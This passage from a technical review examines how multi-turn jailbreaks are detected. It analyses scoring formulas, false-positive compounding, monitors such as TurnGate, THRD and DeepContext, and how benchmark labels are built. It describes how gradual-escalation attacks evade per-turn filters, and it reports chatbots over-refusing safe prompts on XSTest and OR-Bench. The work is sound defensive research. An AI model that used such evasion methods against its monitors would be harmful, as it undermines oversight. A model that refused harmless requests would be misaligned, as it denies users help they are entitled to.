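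The attacks are a bigger problem. Corll found no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections and had to build one. Corll took 5,529 sentences from WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, sorted them into four of the detector's own categories, and combined them into 579 conversations. Some conversations drew on a single category, some drew on several, and some opened with harmless messages. Only nine attacks were written by hand. The recall of 90.8% therefore mostly shows that the formula adds up matches correctly when they are there. It is weak evidence of how often real attackers write sentences that the patterns match.

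The artificial test set also explains a jump in recall that Corll found when varying the persistence factor, which multiplies the match ratio. Between 0.375 and 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition, but the cause is simple arithmetic. If every message matches one category with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.3 plus the persistence factor, so it reaches the threshold of 0.7 when the factor reaches 0.4. About 73 attacks crossed the threshold in that step, many of them presumably because they had exactly this structure. Real attacks would have more varied scores, so an operator has no reason to expect a similar jump at 0.4.

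Corll attributes 39 of the 54 missed attacks to conversations with only one category of weight 0.3 and gives their score as 0.75, but that is above the threshold, so the program should have blocked them. Most likely the patterns failed to match one or more of the messages, since three matches out of four give only 0.6375. In the other 15 missed attacks, harmless opening messages had lowered the match ratio.

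Corll also ran the program on two datasets that weren't built from its categories. SafeMTData contains attacks that escalate gradually, and Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset contains social engineering attempts. Recall was 0% on both, with either the weighted average or the new formula. Corll left these results out of the totals because the attacks use innocuous language that regular expressions can't detect. This fairly describes the tool's scope, but an operator who wants protection against multi-turn jailbreaks in general needs to know about the 0% as well as the 90.8%.

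Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, tested a different word-based scorer, which uses 113 risky terms, 27 word stems and 41 phrases. Their test set has 182 unsafe conversations and 182 benign ones, many of which share a scenario with an unsafe one. At the lowest threshold, the scorer flagged 59.3% of the unsafe conversations and 50.0% of the benign ones, which is only slightly better than chance. At the highest, it flagged 18.1% of the unsafe conversations and 4.9% of the benign ones.

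The same team also tested which words had led to unsafe answers by deleting 15% of the user's words from unsafe conversations and having the chatbot answer again. The words that sounded dangerous were mostly not the ones that made these attacks succeed. Removing the words with the highest risk on the list made the final answer safe in 33.5% of cases, compared with 49.5% for words removed at random. Removing words chosen by a model that had read the whole conversation made the answer safe in 84.3% of cases.

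### More messages, more false flags

Every additional message gives a filter another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of benign messages and its errors are independent, a benign conversation with n messages gets through without a flag with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

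| False positive rate per message | 5 messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

The operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per message to flag only 1% of benign 20-message conversations, and a threshold that strict usually lowers recall a lot. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that take the length of the conversation into account. This keeps the false positive rate steady, but the same message may be flagged in a short conversation and not late in a long one.

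Even a false-positive rate of 1% per message is optimistic for subjects that sound dangerous. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, tested two language models as classifiers on 100 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One model wrongly flagged 16% of them and the other 45%. If errors were independent, the lower rate would produce at least one false positive in 58% of five-message conversations made up of such prompts.

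If errors were independent, adding up scores would be a good remedy. In the example with f = 1%, requiring two flagged messages instead of one would reduce the share of benign 20-message conversations that are flagged from 18% to 1.7%. An attacker whose messages often trigger the filter would still reach two flags quickly.

But false flags tend to cluster in the same conversations. Subramanian and colleagues ran their detector on 587 benign but deliberately difficult conversations, and it flagged 731 of the 3,683 user messages, or 19.8%. The conversations averaged 6.3 user messages each, so if the errors were independent, about 75% of conversations would have had at least one flag. Only 42.2% did, and those averaged almost three flagged messages each. The detector uses the surrounding conversation when it scores a message, which may account for some of the clustering, but a scorer that reads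 messages separately would also produce clusters when the messages in a conversation share a subject.

When false flags cluster in the same conversations, fewer users receive them, but those who do receive more. Clustering also makes the rule that requires two flags less effective at preventing false alarms, because a benign conversation with one false flag probably has others.

### The user who stays on one subject

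A toxicologist who spends an afternoon asking a chatbot about poisons is an obvious case. Suppose her messages score 0.25 each because they mention lethal doses and symptoms, while ordinary messages average 0.10. With k = 0.10, each message adds 0.15 to the cumulative sum, and an alarm set at 1.5 goes off at her tenth message. In general, a steady score s above k triggers an alarm set at A after about

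A / (s − k)

messages. A poisoner who asks about the same substances and gets the same scores also triggers the alarm at the tenth message. Raising k to 0.25 would spare the toxicologist completely, but it would spare the poisoner too.

Peak plus accumulation has the same problem. If it used scores from a harm classifier and every message scored 0.4, both users would get 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85 and the program would block them. Occasionally asking about lunch would lower either user's score without changing what they intend.

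Adding the logits of separate turns wrongly treats every message as new evidence. Suppose a question about poisons is twice as likely to come from a poisoner as from a toxicologist. Adding logits multiplies the odds, so ten such questions would multiply the odds that the user is a poisoner by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That would be correct if the questions were independent evidence, but nine more questions about poisons are unsurprising from someone already known to work on them. If toxicologists and poisoners are equally likely to continue with the subject, the later questions add no evidence, and the correct factor is still 2.

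Repetition is better evidence of harmful intent when innocent users have little reason for it, as when someone sends nearly the same text again. Corll bases the bonus for this on an earlier finding that multi-turn jailbreaks work much like repeated attempts at a single-turn attack, with more attempts giving a higher chance of success. A user who keeps rewording a request after refusals is behaving differently from one who asks new questions about the same subject, though some people repeat themselves because the chatbot misunderstood them.

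### Signals that no message contains

Adding up scores works when attackers' messages score slightly higher on average and each message adds some independent evidence. Suppose attackers' messages average 0.30 and other users' messages average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. For a single message, the averages are half a standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64 if the scores are normally distributed. After n messages, the difference between the average sums is n times as large, but the standard deviation of the sums is only √n times as large. After 16 messages, the average sums are therefore two standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is about 0.92.

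If both groups average 0.20 per message, the expected difference between their totals is still 0 after 16 messages, and the AUROC stays at 0.5 for conversations of any length. Corll's program had this problem with the two datasets it failed on. When no pattern matches, the peak and the match ratio are both 0, and multiplying the match ratio by a larger persistence factor still gives 0.

Scores from a model's internals can fail in the same way. Sheta and colleagues used an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous requests and gradually escalates, and obtained 149 confirmed successful attacks. When they scored each message separately and took the highest score in each conversation, the AUROC against real benign conversations was 0.50. Another 51 runs had crashed, and their records contained only the original harmful request as a single message. Including those runs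 raised the AUROC to 0.59, because a plainly worded harmful request contains the signal that the gradual attacks lacked.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds that harmfulness is hard to detect in the hidden states of early attack turns and easier in those of later turns. Removing the conversation history generally lowered the AUROC, so at least in those experiments, part of the signal came from how a message related to the earlier ones.

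Mishra and colleagues formally define this kind of attack as a conversation that meets three conditions: it is harmful as a whole, every turn scores below the threshold when scored alone, and a scorer that uses the history can still detect the harm. By definition, the maximum turn score in such a conversation is below the threshold, and so is any weighted average, since it can't exceed the maximum. A cumulative sum can detect some of these attacks, but only if enough of the separate scores are above k.

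One test used 240 eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half benign conversations on matching topics. It scored each turn by how far it had drifted from the opening and gave each conversation its highest turn score. This rule had an AUROC of 0.553, and catching 90% of attacks meant flagging two-thirds of the benign conversations. It was almost perfect on two kinds of attack, but on the third, in which a user collects facts about a person bit by bit, it ranked every attack below every benign conversation. GPT-4o-mini, which received the full transcript, separated attacks from benign conversations perfectly. The conversations came from templates, so real ones would be harder to separate, and drift is not a harm score.

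A burglar might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are away until the 14th and later ask how to open a window lock from outside. The first message scores 0 and the second perhaps 0.3. If a woman writes that she has just come back from holiday and then asks the same question, her messages also score 0 and 0.3, so every rule in this section scores the two conversations the same. The conversations differ in what the first message implies about the second, and a scorer can use that only if it receives both messages together.

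## Scoring the whole conversation

A monitor's observation scope is how much of an exchange it receives, such as one of the burglar's messages or both. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes three. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message, the current answer or a little text around them. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session monitor links several conversations and analyses them together.

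The review concludes that turn-level checks are "structurally insufficient" against these attacks. This follows if no single message contains evidence of the user's purpose, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Li and colleagues also base their conclusions about linked conversations on analysis and didn't test a monitor that links them. They add that a monitor can update its assessment after every turn, so a wider scope needn't delay a decision until the conversation ends.

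A detector that sees the whole conversation has more evidence, but it may not use it well. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as jailbreak detectors, giving them either whole conversations or only the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation, perhaps because harmless early messages diluted the evidence.

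### TurnGate and the answer that completes the harm

TurnGate is the monitor that Shen and colleagues place between the chatbot and the user. At each turn, it receives the earlier messages and answers, the new message, and the chatbot's answer to it, which has not yet been sent. It then writes one token, 0 to block the answer or 1 to let it pass. In the experiments, a block ends the conversation.

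The monitor has to find the first turn at which the answer would complete the information needed to achieve a harmful goal, g. Let xₜ be everything the monitor receives at turn t. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if the information in xₜ would enable a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block, t*, is the first one at which Suff is 1. If there is no such turn, t* is infinite and the monitor should let every answer pass.

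Suppose Suff is 0 for the first three turns of a conversation and 1 for the fourth. Blocking at turn 2 withholds a safe answer, and blocking at turn 5 is too late. If the chatbot instead gives only general advice at turn 4, Suff stays at 0 and no block is needed.

The definition is sensibly based on the information in the conversation instead of the user's character. However, applying it requires the goal g, which the monitor doesn't receive. In use, TurnGate has to predict from the conversation which harmful goal, if any, the answers might serve.

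Shen and colleagues built TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model. They first trained it on the correct decision for each turn, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for letting safe answers pass and for blocking exactly at t*, and penalized it for blocking benign conversations, blocking too early or missing t*. The penalty for an early block shrinks as the block gets closer to t*.

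### A label for the first harmful turn

This kind of training requires conversations in which someone has marked t*. Shen and colleagues created them for their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). They started with WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones with similar vocabulary, and used GPT-5.2 to select those about chemistry or cybersecurity. They kept 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each field and made each request the goal of a simulated user.

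A program plays this user. At each point in a conversation, it can try several messages and choose how to continue based on the chatbot's answers. After a refusal, it can return to an earlier point and try another branch. The dataset keeps complete paths from the resulting tree of conversations. For a harmful goal, a judge model given the goal checks after each answer whether the conversation now contains enough information to achieve it. If so, the conversation ends and the judge marks that turn as t*. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the marked turn and confirmed that the information had been insufficient one turn earlier.

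The same program produced the benign conversations by following up on a harmless question until the judge rated it fully answered. The dataset has up to 20 conversations per goal, for a total of about 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign ones. Both kinds use technical vocabulary and end with a full answer, so a monitor can't succeed by blocking every chemical term or every complete explanation. This makes the test much harder than one whose benign conversations are about unrelated topics such as cooking.

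The benign labels are weaker than the harmful ones. The developers set t* to infinity for benign conversations because the simulated user had a harmless goal. The judge checked whether the answers satisfied that goal, but not whether they would also be enough for a harmful one. Two conversations could therefore contain the same information and have opposite labels.

One of the paper's examples comes close to this. A simulated user whose goal is to define drug trafficking asks about its sociology, then migration networks, and finally blind spots in border enforcement. Three other monitors each blocked the conversation at a different turn, and the paper counts all three blocks as errors. The discussion is ordinary criminology, but a smuggler could also ask the last question. The paper labels the conversation "benign" because of the goal the developers gave the simulated user.

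### What other monitors scored

Shen and colleagues kept 15% of the goals for testing, 60 harmful and 60 harmless. These produce about 2,400 conversations, but conversations with the same goal resemble each other, so the results are less precise than they would be with 2,400 independent conversations. In the table, a harmful conversation counts as blocked in time if the monitor stopped it at t* or earlier.

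| Monitor | Harmful conversations blocked in time | Blocked exactly at t* | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 21.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, judging whether the exchange is harmful | 21.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, judging only the user's messages | 58.8% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, first describing the user's intention | 37.7% | 20.3% | 24.8% |
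| GPT-OSS-120B, first describing the user's intention | 95.5% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per conversation | 91.1% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 82.3% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are mainly designed to judge single messages or answers. Even with the full conversation, they blocked harmful conversations barely more often than benign ones here. When GPT-OSS-120B was told to describe the user's intent first, it blocked almost everything, including a slightly larger share of the benign conversations. Asking about intent can evidently make a model block conversations indiscriminately.

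TurnGate is clearly better at separating the two groups, but half of the harmful conversations it stopped in time were stopped early. Reinforcement learning raised the share stopped in time by 20 percentage points, of which 13 came from early blocks. The project page, *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), shows how the evaluation gives early blocks partial credit. If t* is 4, a block at turn 2 gets 2/4, or 0.5. On this scale TurnGate averages 0.602 for harmful conversations. Early blocks matter less here than for real users, because every conversation in this group was heading towards a harmful answer.

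The comparison doesn't show how much it helps to read the prepared answer. GPT-5.2 caught far more harmful conversations when it judged only the user's messages than when it also had the answers, but it also blocked twice as many benign ones. The two versions used different instructions, which may explain the difference. All the trained models in the table receive the answers. Retraining TurnGate without the answers would show how much they contribute.

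TurnGate also performed worse outside the subject it was trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% of benign chemistry conversations, ten times the 2.6% blocked by the version trained on chemistry. The monitor seems to have learned some patterns that transfer between subjects, but also a good deal about what harmful and harmless conversations look like in one field.

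Shen and colleagues also let the attacking program respond to TurnGate's decisions. The program succeeded for 26% of goals with its smallest allowance of attempts and nearly 68% with five times as many, compared with about 77% against the intention-describing monitor. The developers call the added delay negligible, without giving a time in milliseconds. But TurnGate has to wait for the complete answer, so users would no longer see the text appear as the chatbot writes it. Deployed classifiers that judge a question and its answer together can have the same problem.

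### THRD and the weight of earlier turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompts to a language model instead of training a new one. The first prompt rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. A second asks whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and a third asks whether an answer might facilitate harm. A formula combines the three judgements:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

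R is the rating of the current message. The number h is γ if the previous turn's judgement of the history was "unsafe" and 0 otherwise, and r works the same way for the previous answer. The developers choose α, β and γ. The chatbot answers normally if F is at most 2, answers under additional safety constraints if F is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses if F is above 3.5.

Suppose α and β are 0.5 and γ is 2. If both earlier judgements were unfavourable, the square root is 2. A message rated 3 then scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the chatbot refuses. If neither earlier judgement was unfavourable, the same message scores 3 and gets a cautious answer. A message rated 5 always scores 5, because the history's weight falls to zero as the rating approaches the maximum. THRD also has a component that evaluates the messages together and can detect how one bears on another, unlike methods that only add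 up the scores of separate turns.

THRD adds a penalty when each F score over three turns is at least as high as the one before, even if the scores stay the same. The toxicologist from the previous section, whose questions all score alike, would get the penalty from her third message onwards. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. Ma and colleagues chose this rule for settings where missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, and they acknowledge that it may be too strict for general use.

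The team tested THRD on two small chatbots with two automated attack programs, one of which coordinates several models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the chatbot, the program and the set of goals. With THRD, they succeeded in 0.2% to 4.0%. The team compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences for single prompts, which it applied to each turn. These did well against one attack program, but on Qwen2.5-7B the other still succeeded in 63.5% to 86.2% of cases.

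Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using Llama-3-8B and the harder attack program:

| Version of THRD | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the check of earlier answers | 17.1% |
| Without the rating of the current message | 25.4% |
| Without the check of the conversation's history | 26.1% |
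| Without either the history or the answer check | 33.3% |

The history clearly contributes, but the order of the messages seems to matter less. Shuffling the history before the check raised the rate of successful attacks only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one chatbot and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. THRD first refused at the opening message in 18.0% of attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama. Most of its first refusals came at turn 2, so these attacks became recognisable quite early.

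The evidence on false positives is much thinner. Ma and colleagues measured them on XSTest, where refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. But XSTest contains only single questions, with no history, earlier answers, trend or later turns to refuse, so it doesn't test the parts of THRD that make it a defence for conversations. An operator would need to know how many benign conversations contain at least one refusal, since the first refusal ends all further help.

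THRD is also slow. On one consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama, mostly to read the history. Some of this work could run while the user reads the previous answer, because the formula uses judgements from the previous turn. For the same reason, the answer check can't stop a harmful answer, because it runs after the user has received it and can only raise the score of the next message.

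### Carrying a memory from turn to turn

DeepContext avoids rereading the conversation by keeping a running memory of it. Albrethsen and colleagues, who work at the vendor Highflame, use a small encoder to turn each user message into a list of numbers, eₜ. A recurrent network combines this list with hₜ₋₁, the 2,048 numbers it has kept from earlier turns:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new memory, and zₜ controls separately how far each number in the memory moves toward its proposed value. For example, if a number is 0.2, its proposed value is 0.8 and its z is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A classifier then computes a harm score from the new memory and eₜ, so a blatant request can still get a high score even if everything before it was harmless.

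The cumulative sum in the previous section kept only one number and applied the same rule to every score. DeepContext instead learns what to keep. In principle, its memory could hold the fact that the neighbours are away, and it could give the window question a higher score as a result. However, the encoder receives only the user's messages, so the memory doesn't record whether the chatbot refused them or answered in detail.

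The team trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations and other text sequences, about 20% malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations. It found 83% of the attacks, after 4.24 turns on average, and 86% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 benign conversations, or 3.5%. The table compares it with four of the nine baselines, using false positive rates calculated in the same way.

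| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 4% | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 60% | 5% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 57% | 3% | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 42% | 6% | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 2% | 77 ms |

DeepContext is about a thousand times faster than THRD, though the two were timed on different hardware. It is small enough to run without a graphics card, taking 474 milliseconds per turn. Its speed advantage over Granite Guardian is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's discussion lists 1,430 milliseconds per turn for that model. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of DeepContext's flags would be correct.

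The test set also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The attacks come from six collections and the benign conversations from four others, which include instruction-following exercises and function calls. A detector can therefore separate attacks from benign conversations partly by style or format. The attacks are also longer, with a median of 7 turns compared with 4. None of the test conversations were in the training data, but some came from the same collections. A fairer test would leave out whole collections during training and match attacks with benign conversations of similar length and subject.

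Unlike the tests of TurnGate and THRD, this test includes human attackers. At least 70 of the attacks came from people who tried to break chatbots' safeguards for research or at a hacking conference. They probably wrote less predictably than a program would, but they were testing a chatbot, and most presumably had no plans to use the answers.

A hierarchical attention detector encodes each turn separately and then compares the encoded turns with one another. For the message about the window lock, it scores the relevance of each earlier turn and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1. If the scores for three earlier turns are 2, 0 and 0, the first turn gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79, and the others get about 0.11 each. The detector then draws mostly on the first turn, where the burglar mentioned his neighbours. It can also go back to the individual words of a turn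 if the encoding leaves out too much.

The recurrent network has to keep or discard information before later messages show what matters, while the attention detector can return to the message about the neighbours after the window question arrives. The attention detector also needs less computation than comparing every word with every other word. Twenty turns of 200 tokens contain 4,000 tokens in total, which makes 16 million pairs. Comparing tokens only within their own turn takes 20 × 200² = 800,000 comparisons, plus 400 between turns. Any later return to individual words adds to that total. But the attention detector learns from the same sorts of labels as the others, so an operator can't tell from a low error rate on a benchmark whether it has recognised a purpose or only a type of conversation.

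### The shape of an attack

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) try to detect attacks without judging what the user asks for. They convert each message and answer to a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions and treat the conversation as a path through it. They calculate features of this path, such as its total length and the longest stretch over which one coordinate keeps falling. A simple classifier uses these features to predict whether the attack will succeed.

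The first results, with an AUROC of 0.991, reflected the length of the conversations. The attacking program was allowed up to eight turns and stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. Every failed attack ran for all eight, so the classifier only had to recognise long conversations. Removing the number of turns from the features changed almost nothing, because longer conversations also make longer paths.

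Ozmen and Majumdar corrected for this by using only the first six turns of 2,926 conversations that had lasted that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate, assuming normally distributed features, that length had accounted for about 95% of the squared separation between successes and failures. They then shortened the conversations further and compared the classifier with Llama Guard 4, which judges content:

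| Turns available | AUROC from the path | AUROC from Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | not reported |
| 2 | 0.61 | not reported |

A weak signal therefore exists after two turns, while the content classifier does no better than chance with four. Ozmen and Majumdar present this signal as an early warning of "adversarial intent", but all 7,525 conversations in their collection were attacks by the same program, so the intent was the same every time. The label records whether the attack succeeded. The experiment included no benign users, so it can't show whether the path of an attack differs from that of an ordinary conversation.

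The comparison with Llama Guard is also less damaging than it looks, because Llama Guard is designed to recognise harmful content, and Luo and colleagues had already found that an earlier version did no better than chance at predicting which attacks succeed. The classifier might instead be using the path to identify which chatbot was answering. Between 48% and 81% of attacks succeeded, depending on the chatbot, and the features include the path of the chatbot's own answers. If the four chatbots differ in style, the classifier could beat chance by recognising those that attacks more often succeed against. Testing it on each chatbot separately would show how much of the signal remains.

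### Who decided what the users intended

The four evaluations differ in what their labels record and in who wrote the conversations:

| Evaluation | Source of the attacks | Source of the benign cases | What separates the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | A program with a harmful goal | The same program with a harmless goal | The goal that the developers assigned |
| THRD | Two attack programs | Single test questions | Which test set the item belongs to |
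| DeepContext | Attack programs and human testers | Chats, instructions and function calls | Mostly the collection the conversation came from |
| PsychoPass | One attack program | None | Whether the attack succeeded |

MTID comes closest to labelling intent. The goal existed before the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on how suspicious the text looks, as it can when annotators guess a purpose from the words. But the user is simulated, so a detector trained on the dataset learns how one program behaves with harmful and harmless goals.

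Suppose the program produces a certain sequence of chemistry questions in 9% of its harmful conversations and 1% of its benign ones. The dataset has equal numbers of each, so a detector can learn a score of 0.9 for that sequence, which is correct for this dataset. Among real people, 9% of malicious users might ask these questions, but so might 9% of chemistry students, because students often move from one reaction to the next, while the simulated benign user stops when its question is answered. The sequence would then not be evidence of intent. Correcting the score for the low base rate of malicious users wouldn't fix this, because the detector has also learned the wrong frequency for benign users.

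There is already some evidence that this problem is serious. The threshold that Sheta and colleagues chose using synthetic benign conversations flagged more than 90% of real ones. TurnGate's results got worse when only the field of the conversations changed and similar programs still wrote them. It also reduced successful attacks by a different program, though the improvement was smaller, which suggests that it hadn't merely memorised the first program. Shen and colleagues warn that the monitor may reflect regularities of the simulated attacker.

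Even a perfect simulation wouldn't let a monitor distinguish users who send identical text, and a smuggler and a criminologist can have the same conversation about border enforcement. Longer conversations give people more chances to differ. The monitors in this section may well detect such differences, but tests with simulated users can't measure how large they are among real people.

### What real conversations could show

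Of the missing figures, the false positive rate in ordinary use is the easiest to get, because an operator can estimate it without knowing anyone's intent. The operator would run the monitor on a random sample of complete conversations and record its decisions without acting on them, since a block would change what the user writes next. If the monitor flags 50 of 1,000 conversations and at most one of the 1,000 is malicious, at least 49 of the flags are wrong. The operator should break down the rate by subject and length, because a low average could hide constant false flags for toxicologists.

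To get conversations from users who resemble attackers, researchers could ask chemists, security testers and journalists to donate past conversations and describe what they were working on. Their employers or published work could confirm some of these accounts. A profession doesn't prove a harmless purpose, but it is much better evidence than a goal written into a program.

Recall is far harder to measure. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample would need about a million users to include 100 malicious ones, and nobody could identify them from the text alone. The labels would have to come from outside the conversation, for example from a confirmed break-in or a criminal investigation. Such cases overrepresent people who got caught, and investigators may have found some of them because a filter flagged their messages. A detector tested on cases found through a similar filter would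 look better than it is.

A controlled experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign people either a legitimate task or a harmless stand-in for a malicious one, on the same subject, and let them talk to a chatbot in their own way. The participants would still be acting on instructions, but both groups would be people, and random assignment would prevent a detector from succeeding just because attackers and benign users came from different sources.

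## Benign dual-use requests that are flagged as harmful

Filters flag harmless messages either because they misinterpret the wording or because the answer could also help someone do harm. A programmer who asks how to kill a child process wants to close a program that another program has started, so a filter that gives this question a high score for violence has misinterpreted it. An administrator's question about services that accept connections without a password can get a high score even from a filter that interprets it correctly, because the answer would also help an intruder and the filter can't tell from the text whether an intruder is asking.

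When a scorer flags a benign prompt because it misreads the wording, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, a better scorer can fix the error. It can lower that prompt's score without lowering the score of a question about hurting a person, because the two are worded differently. But an administrator and an intruder can send identical text, and no scorer can tell them apart from the prompt alone. The operator then has to decide whether the answer is worth giving to both.

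A flag on a benign request is a misreading if an expert who saw only the text would know that the request was harmless. If the expert would want to know who was asking, a "safe" label in a benchmark only records someone's decision that the answer is acceptable.

### XSTest and misread words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether safe prompts are misread as harmful. It contains 250 handwritten questions, 25 for each of ten types. Every question had to be clearly safe but share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others have a harmless target (weeds in a garden) or a harmless setting (a video game). The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, nonsensical discrimination, and private details of public institutions or fictional characters.

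A chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score on these safe questions, so the team added 200 unsafe ones, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

The team then read three chatbots' answers. Llama 2 with its original safety instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues call the problem lexical overfitting, meaning a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

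Some refusals, however, came from applying a rule too broadly rather than from misreading the question. Llama 2 usually identified video game questions as such but refused anyway, on the grounds that it couldn't advise on killing someone even in a game. Removing the safety instructions, without changing the model, reduced its full refusals from 38% to 14%.

XSTest hardly tests unclear purposes because it mostly uses questions for which the user's purpose barely matters. For example, telling someone the address of the White House does not make them dangerous. One of the few exceptions is a question about blowing up a fake hospital in a film that the user claims to be directing. Answering it is safe only if the film exists or the answer would be harmless anyway.

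### OR-Bench and borderline requests

XSTest soon became easy for newer chatbots. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly. They wanted a larger and harder test, so they used language models to write one.

OR-Bench used Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, to generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After duplicates were removed, Mixtral rewrote each prompt into five that a chatbot ought to answer but might refuse. Three other models then judged the rewritten prompts, and a prompt stayed in if at least two of them called it safe. If they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in if the judges considered the answer safe. The finished benchmark has 80,000 prompts, plus a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the leading models had refused.

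The judges accepted 96% of the prompts that experts labelled safe and 16% of those labelled toxic. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 rewritten prompts were toxic, the judges would accept 864 safe prompts and 16 toxic ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of the prompts were toxic before this step, which would make the final share smaller. But chatbots refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so toxic prompts mislabelled as safe probably make up more of the hard subset than of the whole benchmark.

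OR-Bench covers both prompts that are misread as harmful and prompts whose purpose is unclear. It instructed Mixtral to write prompts that balance "between ethical safety and potential harm", and it uses an example from OpenAI in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same question. Answering it is sensible because the methods are well known and shops benefit from the advice, but these reasons concern the answer rather than the sender's intent. OR-Bench also excluded Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. With stricter judges, some of the same prompts would have counted as harmful.

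Across 32 chatbots, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Models that misread prompts could cause this, since a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse both kinds. Users' unclear purposes could also cause it, because a model with a stricter rule for borderline requests will refuse more prompts of both kinds. The correlation alone can't show which cause matters more.

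### Guard models on XSTest

XSTest was written for chatbots, but developers also use it to measure how often guard models flag safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its guard, LR-Guard, has a false positive rate of 4.00%, or 10 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

LR-Guard classifies a prompt by whether it better supports its strongest harmless interpretation or its strongest harmful one. Its teacher, a guard called ARBITER, writes out this comparison as text. LR-Guard learns to do it internally, in 32 positions added after the prompt: eight for the harmless interpretation, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for weighing them. On the same graphics card, LR-Guard classifies a prompt in about 70 milliseconds, while ARBITER takes more than nine seconds.

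The paper gives false positive rates only for these two guards. The other rates in the table are calculated from each guard's precision and recall, assuming each test used all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

| Guard model | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3.2% | 80.0% |
| RLShield, based on Llama 3.1 | 3.6% | 91.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 95.5% |
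| ARBITER | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 6.8% | 77.5% |
| GradSafe, based on Llama 3.1 | 9.6% | 93.5% |
| RLShield, based on Llama 2 | 11.6% | 96.5% |

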